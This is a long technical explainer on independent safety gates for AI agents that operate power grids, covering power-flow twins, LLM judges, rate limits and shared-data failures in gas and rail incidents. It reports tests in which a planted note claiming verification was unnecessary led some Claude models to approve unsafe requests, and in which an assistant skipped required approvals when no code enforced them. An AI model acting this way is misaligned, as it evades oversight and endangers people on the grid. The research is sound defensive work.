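For a whole grid, let the matrix $A$ record which buses each line joins, let $B$ hold the susceptances, and let $p$ be generation minus demand at each bus. Then $p = A^{\mathsf T} B A\,\theta$ and $f = B A\,\theta$. The computer solves the first equation for the angles $\theta$ and puts them into the second to get the flows $f$. Both equations are linear, so this is very fast. The name "DC" comes from their resemblance to the equations for a direct-current circuit.

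Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 70 MW, join three buses in a triangle. A generator at bus 1 supplies a load at bus 3, and the power flows both directly and through bus 2. The voltage angle difference between buses 1 and 3 is the same along both routes, but the route through bus 2 spreads it over two lines, so each of those lines carries half as much power as the direct line. When the load is 90 MW, the direct line carries 60 MW and the other two carry 30 MW each.

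Now an agent proposes to open the direct line. The twin predicts that all 90 MW would move to the detour, whose lines can carry only 70 MW, so the gate blocks the command. If the load were 60 MW, the detour could carry it and the gate would let the command through.

The check can fail when the gate uses the wrong load. Suppose it uses 60 MW but the true load is 72 MW, which is 20% higher. The gate still approves the command, and the detour ends up 2 MW over its rating. No line was close to its limit beforehand, since the direct line was carrying only 48 MW.

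A safety margin would prevent this. To tolerate a load up to 20% higher than predicted, the gate has to block any command with a predicted load above 70 / 1.2, or about 58 MW. If the true rating might also be 20% below the recorded one, the threshold drops to about 47 MW. This lower threshold leaves a third of the line's nominal capacity unused, and the gate will block many commands that would have done no harm.

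### What the TwinGridShield tests measured

Rafy ran the tests on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small test grid with five generators and 20 lines. The grid comes without usable line ratings, so Rafy gave each line a rating 35% above its normal flow, or 25 MW if that was higher. In each of 1,000 trials, Rafy varied the demand and drew one command from the random command generator. Half the trials were the simulated attacks that produced 421 unsafe commands. In the other half, which represented normal operation, Rafy set the command generator to choose an unsafe command 6% of the time.

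The format check released all 421 unsafe commands. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases in the agent's input released 210 of them, because it missed disguised instructions and instructions planted in a retrieved procedure. TwinGridShield released none of them. It also rejected 40 unsafe commands in the normal half and released every safe command. Of the 461 commands it rejected in total, 330 would have overloaded a line and 66 would have cut off part of the grid. The median check took 0.18 milliseconds, but the test grid was tiny, with only 14 buses.

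The zero is less impressive than it looks, as Rafy acknowledges. Rafy used the same DC model, grid state, ratings and limits as the gate to decide which commands were unsafe, so any program that ran this calculation without bugs would have scored zero. Rafy therefore calls the result conformance, meaning that the software applies its own rule correctly. The result doesn't show whether the rule would keep a real grid safe.

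A second experiment comes closer to answering that question. Rafy changed the simulated grid but not the gate's model, so the gate used wrong figures. The table gives the share of actually unsafe commands that the gate released.

| Size of the error | Demand at each bus wrong by up to this much, in either direction | True line ratings below the recorded ones by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
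| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand do less damage because they partly cancel. If one bus draws more than it does in the gate's model and another draws less, a line between them may still carry nearly the predicted flow. The rating errors did not cancel because every rating was too high. This could happen in practice on a hot, still day, when a line sheds heat poorly and a rating that assumes milder weather is too high.

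The 30% is a share of the unsafe commands, not of all commands, and it depends on ratings Rafy made up, so it is a poor guide to the failure rate on any real grid. The pattern is more likely to hold on real grids. A gate performs much better with random noise than with an error that skews all its records in the same direction, and it can do worse still if someone falsifies data it shares with the agent, as Xia (2026) shows in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*.

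### Language models as checkers

An accurate twin is expensive to build, and no simulator exists for some requirements, such as whether an action respects the intent of a written procedure. An easier option is to have a second LLM review what the first one proposes. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) compared this with other checks on a simulated acetone plant. Their 20 scenarios each had one to three faults, such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling. With no agent, the plant shut down in 18 of them. An LLM agent could change setpoints and start spare pumps, but it had no control over the protection system.

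The kind of check made the most difference with Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model tested. The plant stopped in 13 scenarios when only the format check was used, in 15 when an LLM judge reviewed each action, and in 7 when fixed rules did. Among other things, the rules required that the evidence the agent cited appear in trusted plant records and that the plant's current operating mode allow the action. With three other models, the plant stopped in between 5 and 8 scenarios when either the LLM judge or the rules checked the agent's actions.

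Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so the two extra stops with the judge could be chance, but the judge clearly didn't help the weakest agent. It was a second call to the same model, so it was likely to repeat the first call's mistakes, and it worked from a description of the plant without calculating what the action would do. Mistakenly refusing an action also does harm here, because a plant with a fault usually shuts down if nobody intervenes. All four models are far weaker than the best of late 2026. A stronger judge would presumably do better, but using one model for both jobs would still risk repeating the same mistake.

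Grid-Agent (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its validator agent checks each plan by running a new power flow calculation on a copy of the grid. If the plan has not improved the grid's condition, the software restores the copy and the planner tries again. A conventional solver calculates the numbers, which removes the worst weakness of an LLM judge. But the solver can only detect bad plans, so the system still depends on the planner to produce a good one. Four of the six LLMs tested as planner fixed every test case, while the two weakest fixed 63% and 44%.

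Ordinary code outside the LLM has to have the power to block a command, whatever method is used to check it. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tests an LLM assistant connected to a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. A layer of code enforced four rules, one of which required an operator's approval for certain actions. The rules held in all 1,416 runs of a comparison across four LLMs, including runs under attack, and enforcement took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. Without this layer, the assistant went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required it. The experiment shows that the code enforces the rules, but it doesn't show that the assistant is fit to switch power lines, because the restricted actions were only simulations and forecasts.

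*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a simulator is fallible too, and guarantees nothing about physical outcomes until someone has measured its error against real ones. Engineers can measure that error by running the simulator alongside the real grid for a few months and comparing the flows, then set the margin accordingly. It is much harder to quantify how often an LLM judge will be wrong about situations it has not encountered before.

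For cases with no trustworthy check, the same work describes a robot planner called KnowNo, which learns when to ask for help. The LLM scores each possible next action, and the designers use examples with known answers to set a cutoff score. If exactly one action clears the cutoff, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks a person. This bounds the failure rate across many tasks, provided that new tasks resemble the examples, which rare emergencies on a grid may not.

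### Controllers trained to respect limits

Another approach is to build caution into the controller itself. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error in a simulator, guided by a numerical reward. A hard limit is awkward in such training, because breaking it gives the program only a pass or a fail and no hint about how to improve. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, therefore turn the limits into a cost, which rises with the share of lines over their rating and the share of buses with a voltage out of range. In outline, the controller learns to minimize

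$$J = J_{\text{operation}} + \kappa\, J_{\text{safety}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets the price of a violation. At any finite price, a large enough operating gain can pay for one.

This design uses an LLM only during training, so the LLM never controls the grid. It suggests alternatives to actions that turned out badly, and the simulator tries each suggestion before the result is added to the training data. Training takes 35 hours instead of 5.

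On a simulated grid with 118 buses, at least one line was overloaded 1.0% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning, and a voltage was out of range 4.3% of the time. The method cut these to 0.4% and 1.7%, though 1.7% is still about 25 minutes a day. With the method, the grid ran for an average of 357 steps before collapsing, or about 30 hours if each step is five minutes, compared with about 8 hours under ordinary reinforcement learning.

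It makes sense to combine training of this kind, which makes bad commands rarer, with a gate that stops those that remain. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* takes roughly this approach, pairing a learned controller with a "shield" that simulates each action one step ahead. In a stress test on a 14-bus grid, where each run began with the loss of a line, the learned controller alone lasted 50 of 200 steps on average. With the shield, it lasted 158 steps, and the shield vetoed about 24 actions per run.

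The shield vetoed any action that it predicted would push a line above 98% of its rating, yet the worst line loading in the shielded runs averaged 114%. This is probably because the shield replaced vetoed actions with doing nothing, which does not relieve an overload that the lost line has already caused. With a better controller and the same kind of shield, the runs lasted all 200 steps, line loading peaked at 85%, and the shield rarely vetoed an action. These numbers are preliminary. They come from 20 runs, and the paper still contains a note about inserting its figures. On a larger grid, without the forced outages, every version survived to the end with or without the shield.

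### Sequences of commands

The shield's trouble with existing overloads affects any gate that accepts only safe outcomes. When the grid is already outside the safe set, there may be no single command that can bring it back, and the gate will block even commands that would help. One remedy is to compare each command with doing nothing. One of the checks that Vyas and Mercangöz tested simulates the plant for 30 minutes, both with and without the action. If the simulation with the action stays clear of the protective limits, the check measures how close the plant comes to them. On a scale where 1 is normal operation and 0 is the limit, it rejects an action that brings the plant more than 0.2 closer to the limit than inaction would. Another check can release the best available action even if it only delays a shutdown.

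Longer simulations also catch slow problems, but they can still miss some. Without intervention, the simulated plant shuts down 7 minutes after a reflux pump fails but 71 minutes after a feed pump fails. A 30-minute simulation that began when the feed pump failed would end 41 minutes before the shutdown, though other warning signs might appear sooner.

Commands that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. In the three-bus grid at 60 MW, opening the direct line is safe because the detour can carry the full load. Opening the line from bus 1 to bus 2 instead is also safe. If a gate checks both commands against the same snapshot of the grid, it releases both, and bus 3 loses its supply. The gate therefore has to update its twin after each release, before checking the next command. Rafy tested only single commands and lists attacker-chosen sequences as a topic for future study.

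Even one correct approval can leave the grid vulnerable. After the direct line opens at 60 MW, demand may climb to 75 MW in the evening and overload the detour without any further command. A fault on either remaining line would also black out bus 3, whereas the full triangle could have lost any one line at 60 MW. Grid operators normally follow the N-1 rule, which requires the system to survive the loss of any single component. A gate with N-1 in its safe set would refuse to open the direct line at any load. It would also need far more computation, because it would have to repeat the prediction for every component that might fail.

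A gate that judges one command at a time could also block the first step of a rescue, because a rescue sometimes needs several steps and the first may make things slightly worse. For four of the scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action, among those they evaluated, that would have saved the plant, though a sequence of actions might have.

### Voltage and oscillations

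DC power flow leaves out line resistance, changes in voltage magnitude, and reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work but strongly affects voltage. *Differentiable Power-Flow Optimization* (2026) puts the typical error in the resulting flows at around 20%. A DC gate with perfect data can therefore be about as wrong as in the harshest of Rafy's tests. It also can't warn of voltage problems, because it assumes that voltage magnitude never changes.

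Planners face the same problem. *AC Assessment of DC Power Flow Screening for Data Center Hosting Capacity* (2026) explains that a data center site can pass a DC screening and then break a limit on voltage, reactive power or line loading in the full AC calculation. Electricity markets often work in two stages for this reason. According to *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow* (2025), a popular procedure sets the generators' output with a DC calculation and then runs an AC one to find the voltages.

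A gate can do the same, and Xia's experiments already use an AC twin. If a grid is too large for a full AC calculation on every command, one compromise is the extended DC method in *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025), which captures voltage changes after a line outage and has much smaller errors than the standard DC method.

An AC check is especially valuable when the agent learned from DC calculations. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains an LLM to imitate a DC optimizer's decisions about which lines to open when a utility cuts power to prevent wildfires. A DC check would miss the same voltage problems as that agent.

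The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025 involved much that a DC model leaves out. In the half hour before it, the grid had two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swing back and forth across a wide area. The steps operators took to calm the swings inadvertently raised the voltage, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, estimated that damping during the oscillations was close to zero, which suggests that the steps did little to calm them. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, summarizes the final investigation, which found many interacting causes, including gaps in voltage control. Voltage rose quickly, generators disconnected one after another, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

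If an AI agent had proposed the same steps, a DC gate could not have blocked them over voltage, because it does not predict voltage. An AC gate would have predicted higher voltages, though perhaps still within limits at that point. Neither would have shown the oscillations, because both calculate only the condition in which the grid settles. Showing the oscillations requires a dynamic simulation, which follows generators and their controls through fractions of a second.

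Dynamic simulations are slow and need detailed data about every large generator, so engineers usually run them in advance and convert the results into simple limits, such as a maximum flow between two regions. A gate can include those limits in its safe set with almost no added delay. But like relay settings, these limits are reliable only for the operating patterns the engineers studied.

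## When the agent and its checker rely on the same wrong data

A gate can calculate every flow correctly and still approve a command that breaks a limit on the real network, because its data about the network may be false. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure. If the agent uses the same data, it proposes the command for the same reason the gate approves it.

Suppose an agent proposes an unsafe command in 5% of cases and the gate misses 5% of unsafe commands. If the two errors are unrelated, a wrong approval occurs in 5% of 5% of cases, or 0.25%. Now suppose that in a further share $q$ of cases, say 2%, a sensor or record that both systems use is false in a way that misleads both. With $p_a$ and $p_g$ for the two unrelated error rates, the chance of a wrong approval becomes

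$$q + (1-q)\,p_a\,p_g = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 \approx 2.2\%$$

That is nine times as high, and even a perfect agent and a perfect gate would only bring it down to 2%. Improving either one achieves little until someone fixes the data. Official investigators have documented two failures of this kind in conventional equipment, one on a gas network and one on a railway.

### The Merrimack Valley gas disaster

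In and around Lawrence, Massachusetts, an old gas network supplied homes at roughly the pressure that stoves and boilers use, and the houses had no regulators of their own. Fourteen stations reduced the gas from about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) to about half a psi. Each station had two regulators in series, a "worker" that controlled the pressure and a "monitor" that was supposed to take over if the worker failed. Each regulator sensed the pressure in the main through its own small pipe, called a sensing line.

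The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) describes how both pressure regulators failed together. The local utility, Columbia Gas, was replacing a cast-iron main with a plastic one. Shortly before 4 p.m. on September 13, 2018, a crew cut off the old main, as its instructions required. At a regulator station half a mile away, both sensing lines were still connected to that main. As the pressure in the abandoned pipe fell, both regulators opened to raise it. Because the pipe was cut off, opening them could not raise its pressure, so they opened all the way and high-pressure gas flowed into the network.

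Gas appliances set buildings on fire, and several homes exploded. An 18-year-old died when a chimney fell on the car he was sitting in, 22 people went to the hospital, and 131 buildings were damaged. Authorities asked more than 50,000 people to leave. The utility shut off gas to 10,894 customers and needed three months to restore it to most of them.

The utility's monitoring center in Columbus, Ohio, recorded the pressure rise at 3:57 p.m. and received its first alarm at 4:04. The controller there called a technician two minutes later but could do little else, because the center could not operate the network remotely. At 4:30 a technician at the station heard gas rushing through the regulators and shut them off. By then, sensors elsewhere on the network had been providing correct pressure readings for half an hour, but no automatic valve acted on them.

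Both regulators worked properly when investigators tested them afterward. The station also complied with the federal rule that a single incident, such as a vehicle crash, must not disable both devices. The monitor regulator could protect the town if the worker regulator broke, but not if both received the same false pressure signal. Engineers call this a common mode failure.

The planning had a similar weakness. The engineer who prepared the work relied largely on the utility's digital map. Neither the map nor the station drawings showed the sensing lines, and two formal reviews missed the omission. The department that maintained the regulators did not sign either review, although its technicians carried books that showed where the lines ran. An AI agent planning the job from the same map would probably have made the same mistake, and a gate that checked the plan against that map would have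 approved it.

A nearly identical accident had happened in El Paso in 1977. The NTSB recommended that federal rules require protection that no single operator error or equipment failure can defeat. Columbia Gas's parent company mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs and began installing automatic pressure controls. The rebuilt network in the Merrimack Valley has a regulator at each customer's meter, so excess pressure in the main is very unlikely to reach many homes at once.

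### The missing speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a signaling computer sends each train its permitted speed by radio, and a screen in the cab displays it. The track has no signs for temporary speed restrictions. In October 2017, seven of these restrictions were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train.

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how the restrictions disappeared. Just after 11 p.m. on October 19, the signaling computer restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year when it detected a conflict its software could not handle. The restart erased the temporary restrictions from its memory. A second computer should have sent them again but didn't, because part of its software had stopped, probably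 due to a corrupted database.

The designers had provided a check for this situation. Before trains could run again, the signalers had to compare the restrictions on a screen with a printed list. The two matched, but the software that had stopped was also responsible for updating the screen, so the screen still showed the restrictions from before the restart, with green flags marking them as active. The same fault enabled the button for resuming service, which should have stayed locked. Service resumed at about 11:19 p.m.

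The next morning, four trains ran along the coast without the speed restrictions. At about 10:02, the fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. A person who could see 200 meters of track would have had 9 seconds to cross instead of 24. Nobody was hurt. The driver reported a fault in the information on the cab screen, and a technician then discovered that the data was missing. The first three drivers had reported nothing, although drivers also receive a weekly notice of the restrictions that does not depend on the signaling computer.

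The signaling computer had to meet the highest of four safety levels, while the second computer met only the second lowest. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signalers' check to compensate for the lower level. According to RAIB, however, the design requirements did not call for the data on the screen to travel by a separate path. Alarms monitored the data links on either side of the software that stopped, but not the software itself.

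The check didn't work, and it may even have made things worse because Ansaldo relied on it instead of fixing the underlying weakness. For a French high-speed line, Ansaldo had changed a similar system to store restrictions in memory that survives a restart. It considered the change unnecessary in Wales because the signalers were checking the screen.

After the incident, the control center began requiring a second restart after each automatic one and had staff check the restrictions on a separate data logger. Stewart (2024) reports in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* that Britain's rail regulator has closed the recommendation for a permanent technical fix.

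### Testing a gate with false data

Xia used a simulated local grid to study the same weakness in gates for AI agents. Rooftop and commercial solar panels raise the voltage on nearby lines when they export power, so a utility may cap their exports. Lifting a cap is safe only if every voltage stays within 5% of its nominal value. To judge this, the utility estimates the present voltages from a few sensors of its own, demand forecasts, and data that the solar equipment sends through its vendors' cloud services.

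The simulation used the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test network, with 26 solar installations. The agent and gate had access only to the utility's model and estimate, not to the simulation's true version of the grid. Xia made all 1,654 requests difficult. The unsafe ones would push the highest voltage just over the limit, and the safe ones would leave it less than 1% below it.

With correct data, an AC twin gate approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones. When Xia simulated an attacker who controlled the solar data, it approved 95% of the unsafe requests. The gate included bad-data detection, which looks for readings that don't fit with the others. This works well where measurements overlap, because if three meters measure nearly the same voltage, a false reading stands out. But little else on a local grid measures the output of a particular solar installation,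 so the estimate follows a false reading almost completely. In Xia's estimator, only about 1% of a change in a typical solar power reading showed up as a disagreement between the reading and the estimate.

The table compares several remedies. All the independent readings come from four customers' smart meters, which report to the utility by a route the attacker does not control.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved with false solar data | Safe requests rejected with correct data |
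|---|---|---|
| Twin with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the solar equipment for its voltages again | 94% | 3% |
| Checks whether independent meters agree with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates the final voltage from independent meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Same, followed by a small trial action | 3.1% | 22% |

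Safety margins work well against modest random errors but were nearly useless here. An attacker who knows the margin can choose false data that falls just inside it, and a margin wide enough to help also blocks safe requests. Asking the solar equipment again did not help either, because the attacker repeated the false answer.

### Three rules for an independent check

Xia's first rule is to verify the claim that the action is safe, and not merely the estimate behind it. On a 240-volt supply, the upper limit is 252 volts. Suppose the estimate puts a house at 248.5 volts and the twin predicts that the action will add 3. The result is 251.5, and an ordinary gate approves. An independent meter at the house reads 250. The difference of 1.5 volts is only about twice the meter's typical error, so a test for disagreement might well ignore it. But adding the predicted 3 volts to the meter reading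 gives 253, which is over the limit. In symbols, the gate requires

$$y_j + \Delta\hat{v}_j \le V_{\max}$$

at each meter $j$ it consults, where $y_j$ is the reading and $\Delta\hat{v}_j$ the predicted rise. The false estimate of the present voltage no longer appears in the calculation.

This check rejected 21% of safe requests, and meter errors also explain most of those rejections. It rejected 56% of the safe requests that would have ended within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that would have ended between 0.75% and 1% below it. It would almost never reject ordinary requests, which end further from the limit.

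Letting the readings override the estimate also matters. When Xia fed the same four readings into the estimator with the other data, they corrected only about a sixth of the error, because the estimator weighed them against the false data. At settings meant to reject safe requests equally often, this approach approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check. Setting the estimator to give all solar data very little weight reduced that to about 10%, but a utility would have to know beforehand which source to distrust. When only one company's solar data was false, this version of the estimator did better than the direct check.

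The next rule is to choose the meters, and predict the effect of the action, from information that an attacker can't influence. Xia's gate picks the houses where the action should raise the voltage most. A gate that instead picks the houses with the highest estimated voltages can miss the house in danger, because false data can make that house's voltage look low. In the tests, choosing meters by estimated voltage raised unsafe approvals from 3.2% to 15%.

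The twin calculated the predicted rise partly from the solar equipment's reported output, so false reports could make a large action look small. When Xia let the simulated attacker tailor the false data to each gate, the independent gate approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia then changed the twin to start from the export caps that the utility itself had set, which it knows without outside reports. Approvals fell to 20%. Most of the approved requests would have exceeded the limit only slightly, and the gate approved 1.7% of requests that would exceed it by more than 0.5%. The 20% is a better guide than the 3.1% to how the gate would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

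When the utility's records may be wrong, the last rule is to test the twin's prediction with a small trial action. The gate releases half of the requested change, reads the meters again and compares the actual rise with the prediction. If the readings leave too little room for half, it releases a quarter. A meter that always reads slightly high doesn't affect this comparison, because its error cancels when the gate subtracts one reading from the other.

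Suppose the twin predicts a rise of 1.5 volts from the half step and the meter shows a rise of 2.5. The full action would then add about 5 volts instead of 3, so the gate rejects it. Random noise in the difference between two readings is about 0.34 volts, so a 1-volt discrepancy is fairly easy to detect. With a quarter step, the discrepancy would be only half a volt, which could be noise.

The trial did almost nothing against false solar data, because the twin's prediction was roughly right in those tests, but it helped when the utility's records were wrong. Local grids have three sets of wires, called phases, and a utility may list a solar installation on the wrong one. The twin then predicts a voltage rise on the wrong wires. With these errors, the ordinary twin gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. Recalculating from the meters reduced this to 28%, and adding the trial reduced it to 12%.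 The trial carries a small risk because it changes the real grid. It never pushed a voltage over the limit when the records were correct, but it did so in 0.1% of tests with wrong phase records.

### Claude models as the proposing agent

These results don't depend on what proposes the action, so Xia ran further tests with three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) as the agent. Each model had tools to run the estimator and the twin, read independent meters and make one trial action. It could approve all or part of a request, reject it or refer it to a person.

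Contrary to Xia's expectation, the models did not make the same mistakes as the ordinary gate. They read the independent meters in 89% to 100% of cases without being told to, and detected when the readings were above the estimate. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false solar data caused a violation, whereas a simple script that accepted the estimate caused one every time.

The models were less reliably cautious when Xia tampered with the request by adding a note, supposedly from the company making it, that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong place. Opus ignored the note. When Xia applied the independent gate to the models' decisions, it removed all three unsafe approvals.

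The models were also more cautious than necessary. In safe cases with correct data, they released 68% to 76% of the power requested, mostly because they approved requests only in part. The script released 96% with the independent gate checking its decisions. A good gate might therefore let a utility use a less cautious agent and get more solar power from the same lines.

In a separate experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the complete gate as a tool. In one version, using it was optional, and the grid carried out whatever the model decided. In the other, using it was mandatory, and the grid carried out an action only if the gate had issued a digital token for that exact action.

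| Agent | Used the gate when optional | Violations when optional | Violations when mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% of cases | 10 of 164 unsafe requests | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Script that never uses the gate | 0% | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Making the gate mandatory did not reduce the Claude models' violations, and the slight increases could be chance. The models were already using the gate, and nearly all the remaining violations were actions it had wrongly approved, mostly because the phase records were wrong.

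The requirement prevented every violation by the script, but it also kept the script from releasing any power. It protects against agents that skip the check and has little downside for agents that don't. Other agents may be less diligent than these. The assistant that Mylonas and colleagues tested skipped required approvals when no code enforced them. Xia's tests also covered only one family of models, and the simulated attacker did not adapt to the models' habits.

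### Errors passed from one agent to another

A team of agents can also introduce errors into its own data. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) simulated a rural grid with wind farms, solar panels and batteries. One agent forecast demand and renewable output, another estimated the voltages, and a third, a small language model, decided how to charge the batteries and how much renewable power to cut. Each agent passed on its numbers without indicating how uncertain they were, and the next agent treated them as measurements.

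Bahi and Masrur inserted errors such as misplaced units, reversed signs and resent old messages. Errors by the forecaster and the estimator often changed what the dispatching agent wrote, but only 3 of 257 such episodes ended in an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the dispatching agent's own messages. In the worst case, no measurement was faulty and no agent reported a problem, but a scaling error pushed seven points on the grid above the voltage limit.

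GridAnchor is software that sits between the agents and the equipment. It compares the agents' numbers with one another and with measurements. For example, the forecast demand minus the forecast generation, plus losses, should match the power that the substation meter records. When a number in the forecast looks wrong, GridAnchor replaces it with the last value that passed the checks and runs the later agents again. If the proposed action still looks wrong, GridAnchor makes the smallest change to it that should keep voltages within limits.

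Over 16 simulated days, the unprotected agents carried out about 38 faulty actions per run. With GridAnchor they carried out none, and no voltage left its permitted range. Two simpler checks, ordinary bad-data detection and a twin, did nearly as well when each was combined with the same repair steps. With either one, voltages were out of range only 0.0002% of the time, compared with 0.07% without protection. Adjusting every action to fit the voltage limits, without trying to detect errors, also prevented all violations but wasted about 50% more renewable energy than GridAnchor. For a utility, the repair steps may therefore matter more than the choice of detector.

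GridAnchor missed most old messages that were internally consistent, and most forecasting errors at a single point. Local errors are hard to detect because the substation meter is accurate to about 0.5%, or 50 kilowatts (kW) when 10 MW flows through it. The grid's 96 loads each draw about 110 kW at their peak, so a 40% error in one of them, about 44 kW, falls within the meter's margin of error.

A check that used five separately trained forecasters was the best at catching forecasts that Bahi and Masrur had altered. But it flagged only 19% of the demand errors that the original forecaster made by itself, compared with 27% for GridAnchor, because all five had learned from the same data. Agreement among such models may provide little more evidence than a single model's forecast.

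The low figure of 3 in 257 is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation in which the measurements were correct apart from ordinary noise. GridAnchor relies on those measurements, so false sensor data could mislead it too.

### The cost and limits of independence

Independent sensing can be inexpensive when the sensors already exist, as smart meters do on many local grids. Xia's full gate needed an average of 3.5 readings per request. Reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes, which is acceptable for lifting an export cap but much too slow for an emergency. A utility could reserve the check for requests that come near a limit in the twin, but it would have to define "near" broadly, because false data can also make a dangerous request look comfortably safe.

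Making meters more accurate helps more than adding meters. With one meter, the gate approved 19% of unsafe requests under the original attack. With sixteen, it approved only 0.2%, but the share of safe requests it rejected rose from 11% to 37%, because an error in any extra meter can block a safe action. When Xia reduced the meters' typical fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1%, both kinds of mistake became less common. For the check without the trial action, the share of unsafe requests approved fell from 4% to 1.4%, and the share of safe requests rejected fell from 36% to 9%.

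A source can also be independent in only some respects. The smart meters send their readings by a separate route, but the record of which phase each meter is on comes from the same database as the twin's. A wrong entry can therefore cause errors in both, which is one reason the gate did worst with phase errors. If nobody is attacking the solar data, however, querying the solar equipment again is nearly as informative as reading the smart meters. Separate software doesn't guarantee independence either. Xia cites a 1986 experiment in which independently written programs failed together more often than independence would predict.

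An operator can look for shared weaknesses by listing every sensor, record and program behind the agent's proposal, doing the same for the gate's approval, and comparing the two lists. This takes patience, because the overlap may be several steps back, as it was in the software behind the Cambrian signalers' screen. The lists will also miss any dependency that is missing from the records used to make them. In Lawrence, a search of the digital map would not have revealed that both regulators depended on the old main, and someone would have had to ask the technicians who maintained the regulators.

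## Limits on speed, size and simultaneous action

A limit on how fast or how far an agent may move equipment still works when false data leads a gate to release a wrong command, because enforcing the limit takes only a clock and a record of the agent's recent commands. If the limit is tight enough, people have time to notice the error and stop it before it does much harm.

Older equipment is often physically unable to change quickly. A coal plant's boiler takes time to heat up, and a large valve takes time to close. Batteries and solar farms connect to the grid through power electronics that can change their output almost instantly, so any limit on their speed has to come from software.

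### Five limits for a grid battery

Suppose an AI agent controls a battery that can charge or discharge at up to 100 MW. Without limits, the agent could switch the battery from full charging to full discharging, a change of 200 MW, in under a second. The table shows five limits an engineer might set, with made-up figures.

| Limit | Reason for the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp rate: how fast the output may change | Other plants can follow a change of 30 MW per minute, and ordinary changes in demand take up 20 of that | 10 MW per minute |
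| Maximum step: the largest change in one command | A 25 MW change moves the local voltage by 1%, the most the utility accepts from one action | 25 MW |
| Minimum time between changes | The control room's analysis software reports on the grid every 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Action budget: the number of changes per period | Operators can follow only so many changes, and switching wears out equipment | 6 per hour |
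| Total cap: the largest departure from the operator's plan | The local grid can survive a sudden loss of 100 MW | 100 MW |

Under these limits, a faulty agent needs four commands and 17.5 minutes to reach the cap. Operators who step in after 6 minutes will find the battery 35 MW away from the plan. The cap has to match the sudden loss of power the grid can withstand, because the battery might fail while it is off plan. If it was supposed to be idle but is discharging 100 MW when it fails, the grid loses all 100 MW at once.

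The importance of a minimum time between changes is easy to underestimate. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) explains that some loads and transformers respond to a change on the grid only after a delay, and that analysis tools typically run every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. An agent or person who acts again before the next run is relying on information that the previous action has made out of date.

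Traffic signals have similar limits. Once a light turns green, it stays green for a minimum time, often 5 to 15 seconds, so that drivers who have started moving can get through. A yellow light and a moment of red on all approaches then clear the junction before the other road gets its green. For cars at speed $v$, with reaction time $t_r$, braking rate $b$, junction width $w$ and car length $L$, the usual formulas on a level road are

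$$t_{\text{yellow}} = t_r + \frac{v}{2b}, \qquad t_{\text{all red}} = \frac{w+L}{v}$$

A yellow light is timed so that a driver too far away to reach the junction before it ends has room to stop. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 3 meters per second squared, the yellow lasts 3.3 seconds. A 6-meter car needs another 1.9 seconds to cross a 20-meter junction, so each change takes about 5 seconds. If an agent gave each road only 10 seconds of green, changes would take up a third of the time, so rapid switching wastes capacity even when it is safe.

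An agent that retimes signals also needs a maximum step, such as 4 seconds more or less green per cycle, and a limit on how often it can change the coordination between neighboring junctions. After such a change, the signals can take several cycles to get back in step, and traffic flows badly in the meantime. A few of these changes per hour are probably enough.

### Capping a fleet of car chargers

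A company that controls many home chargers needs a cap that applies to the whole fleet. If 200,000 chargers start together at 7 kW each, demand rises by 1,400 MW, which affects the grid about as much as losing a large power station.

When demand exceeds generation, the spinning machines in power stations slow down and the grid's frequency falls. The energy stored in their rotation, called inertia, determines how fast. For a shortfall $\Delta P$, a normal frequency $f_0$ and stored energy $E$, the frequency at first falls at a rate of

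$$\frac{\Delta P\, f_0}{2E}$$

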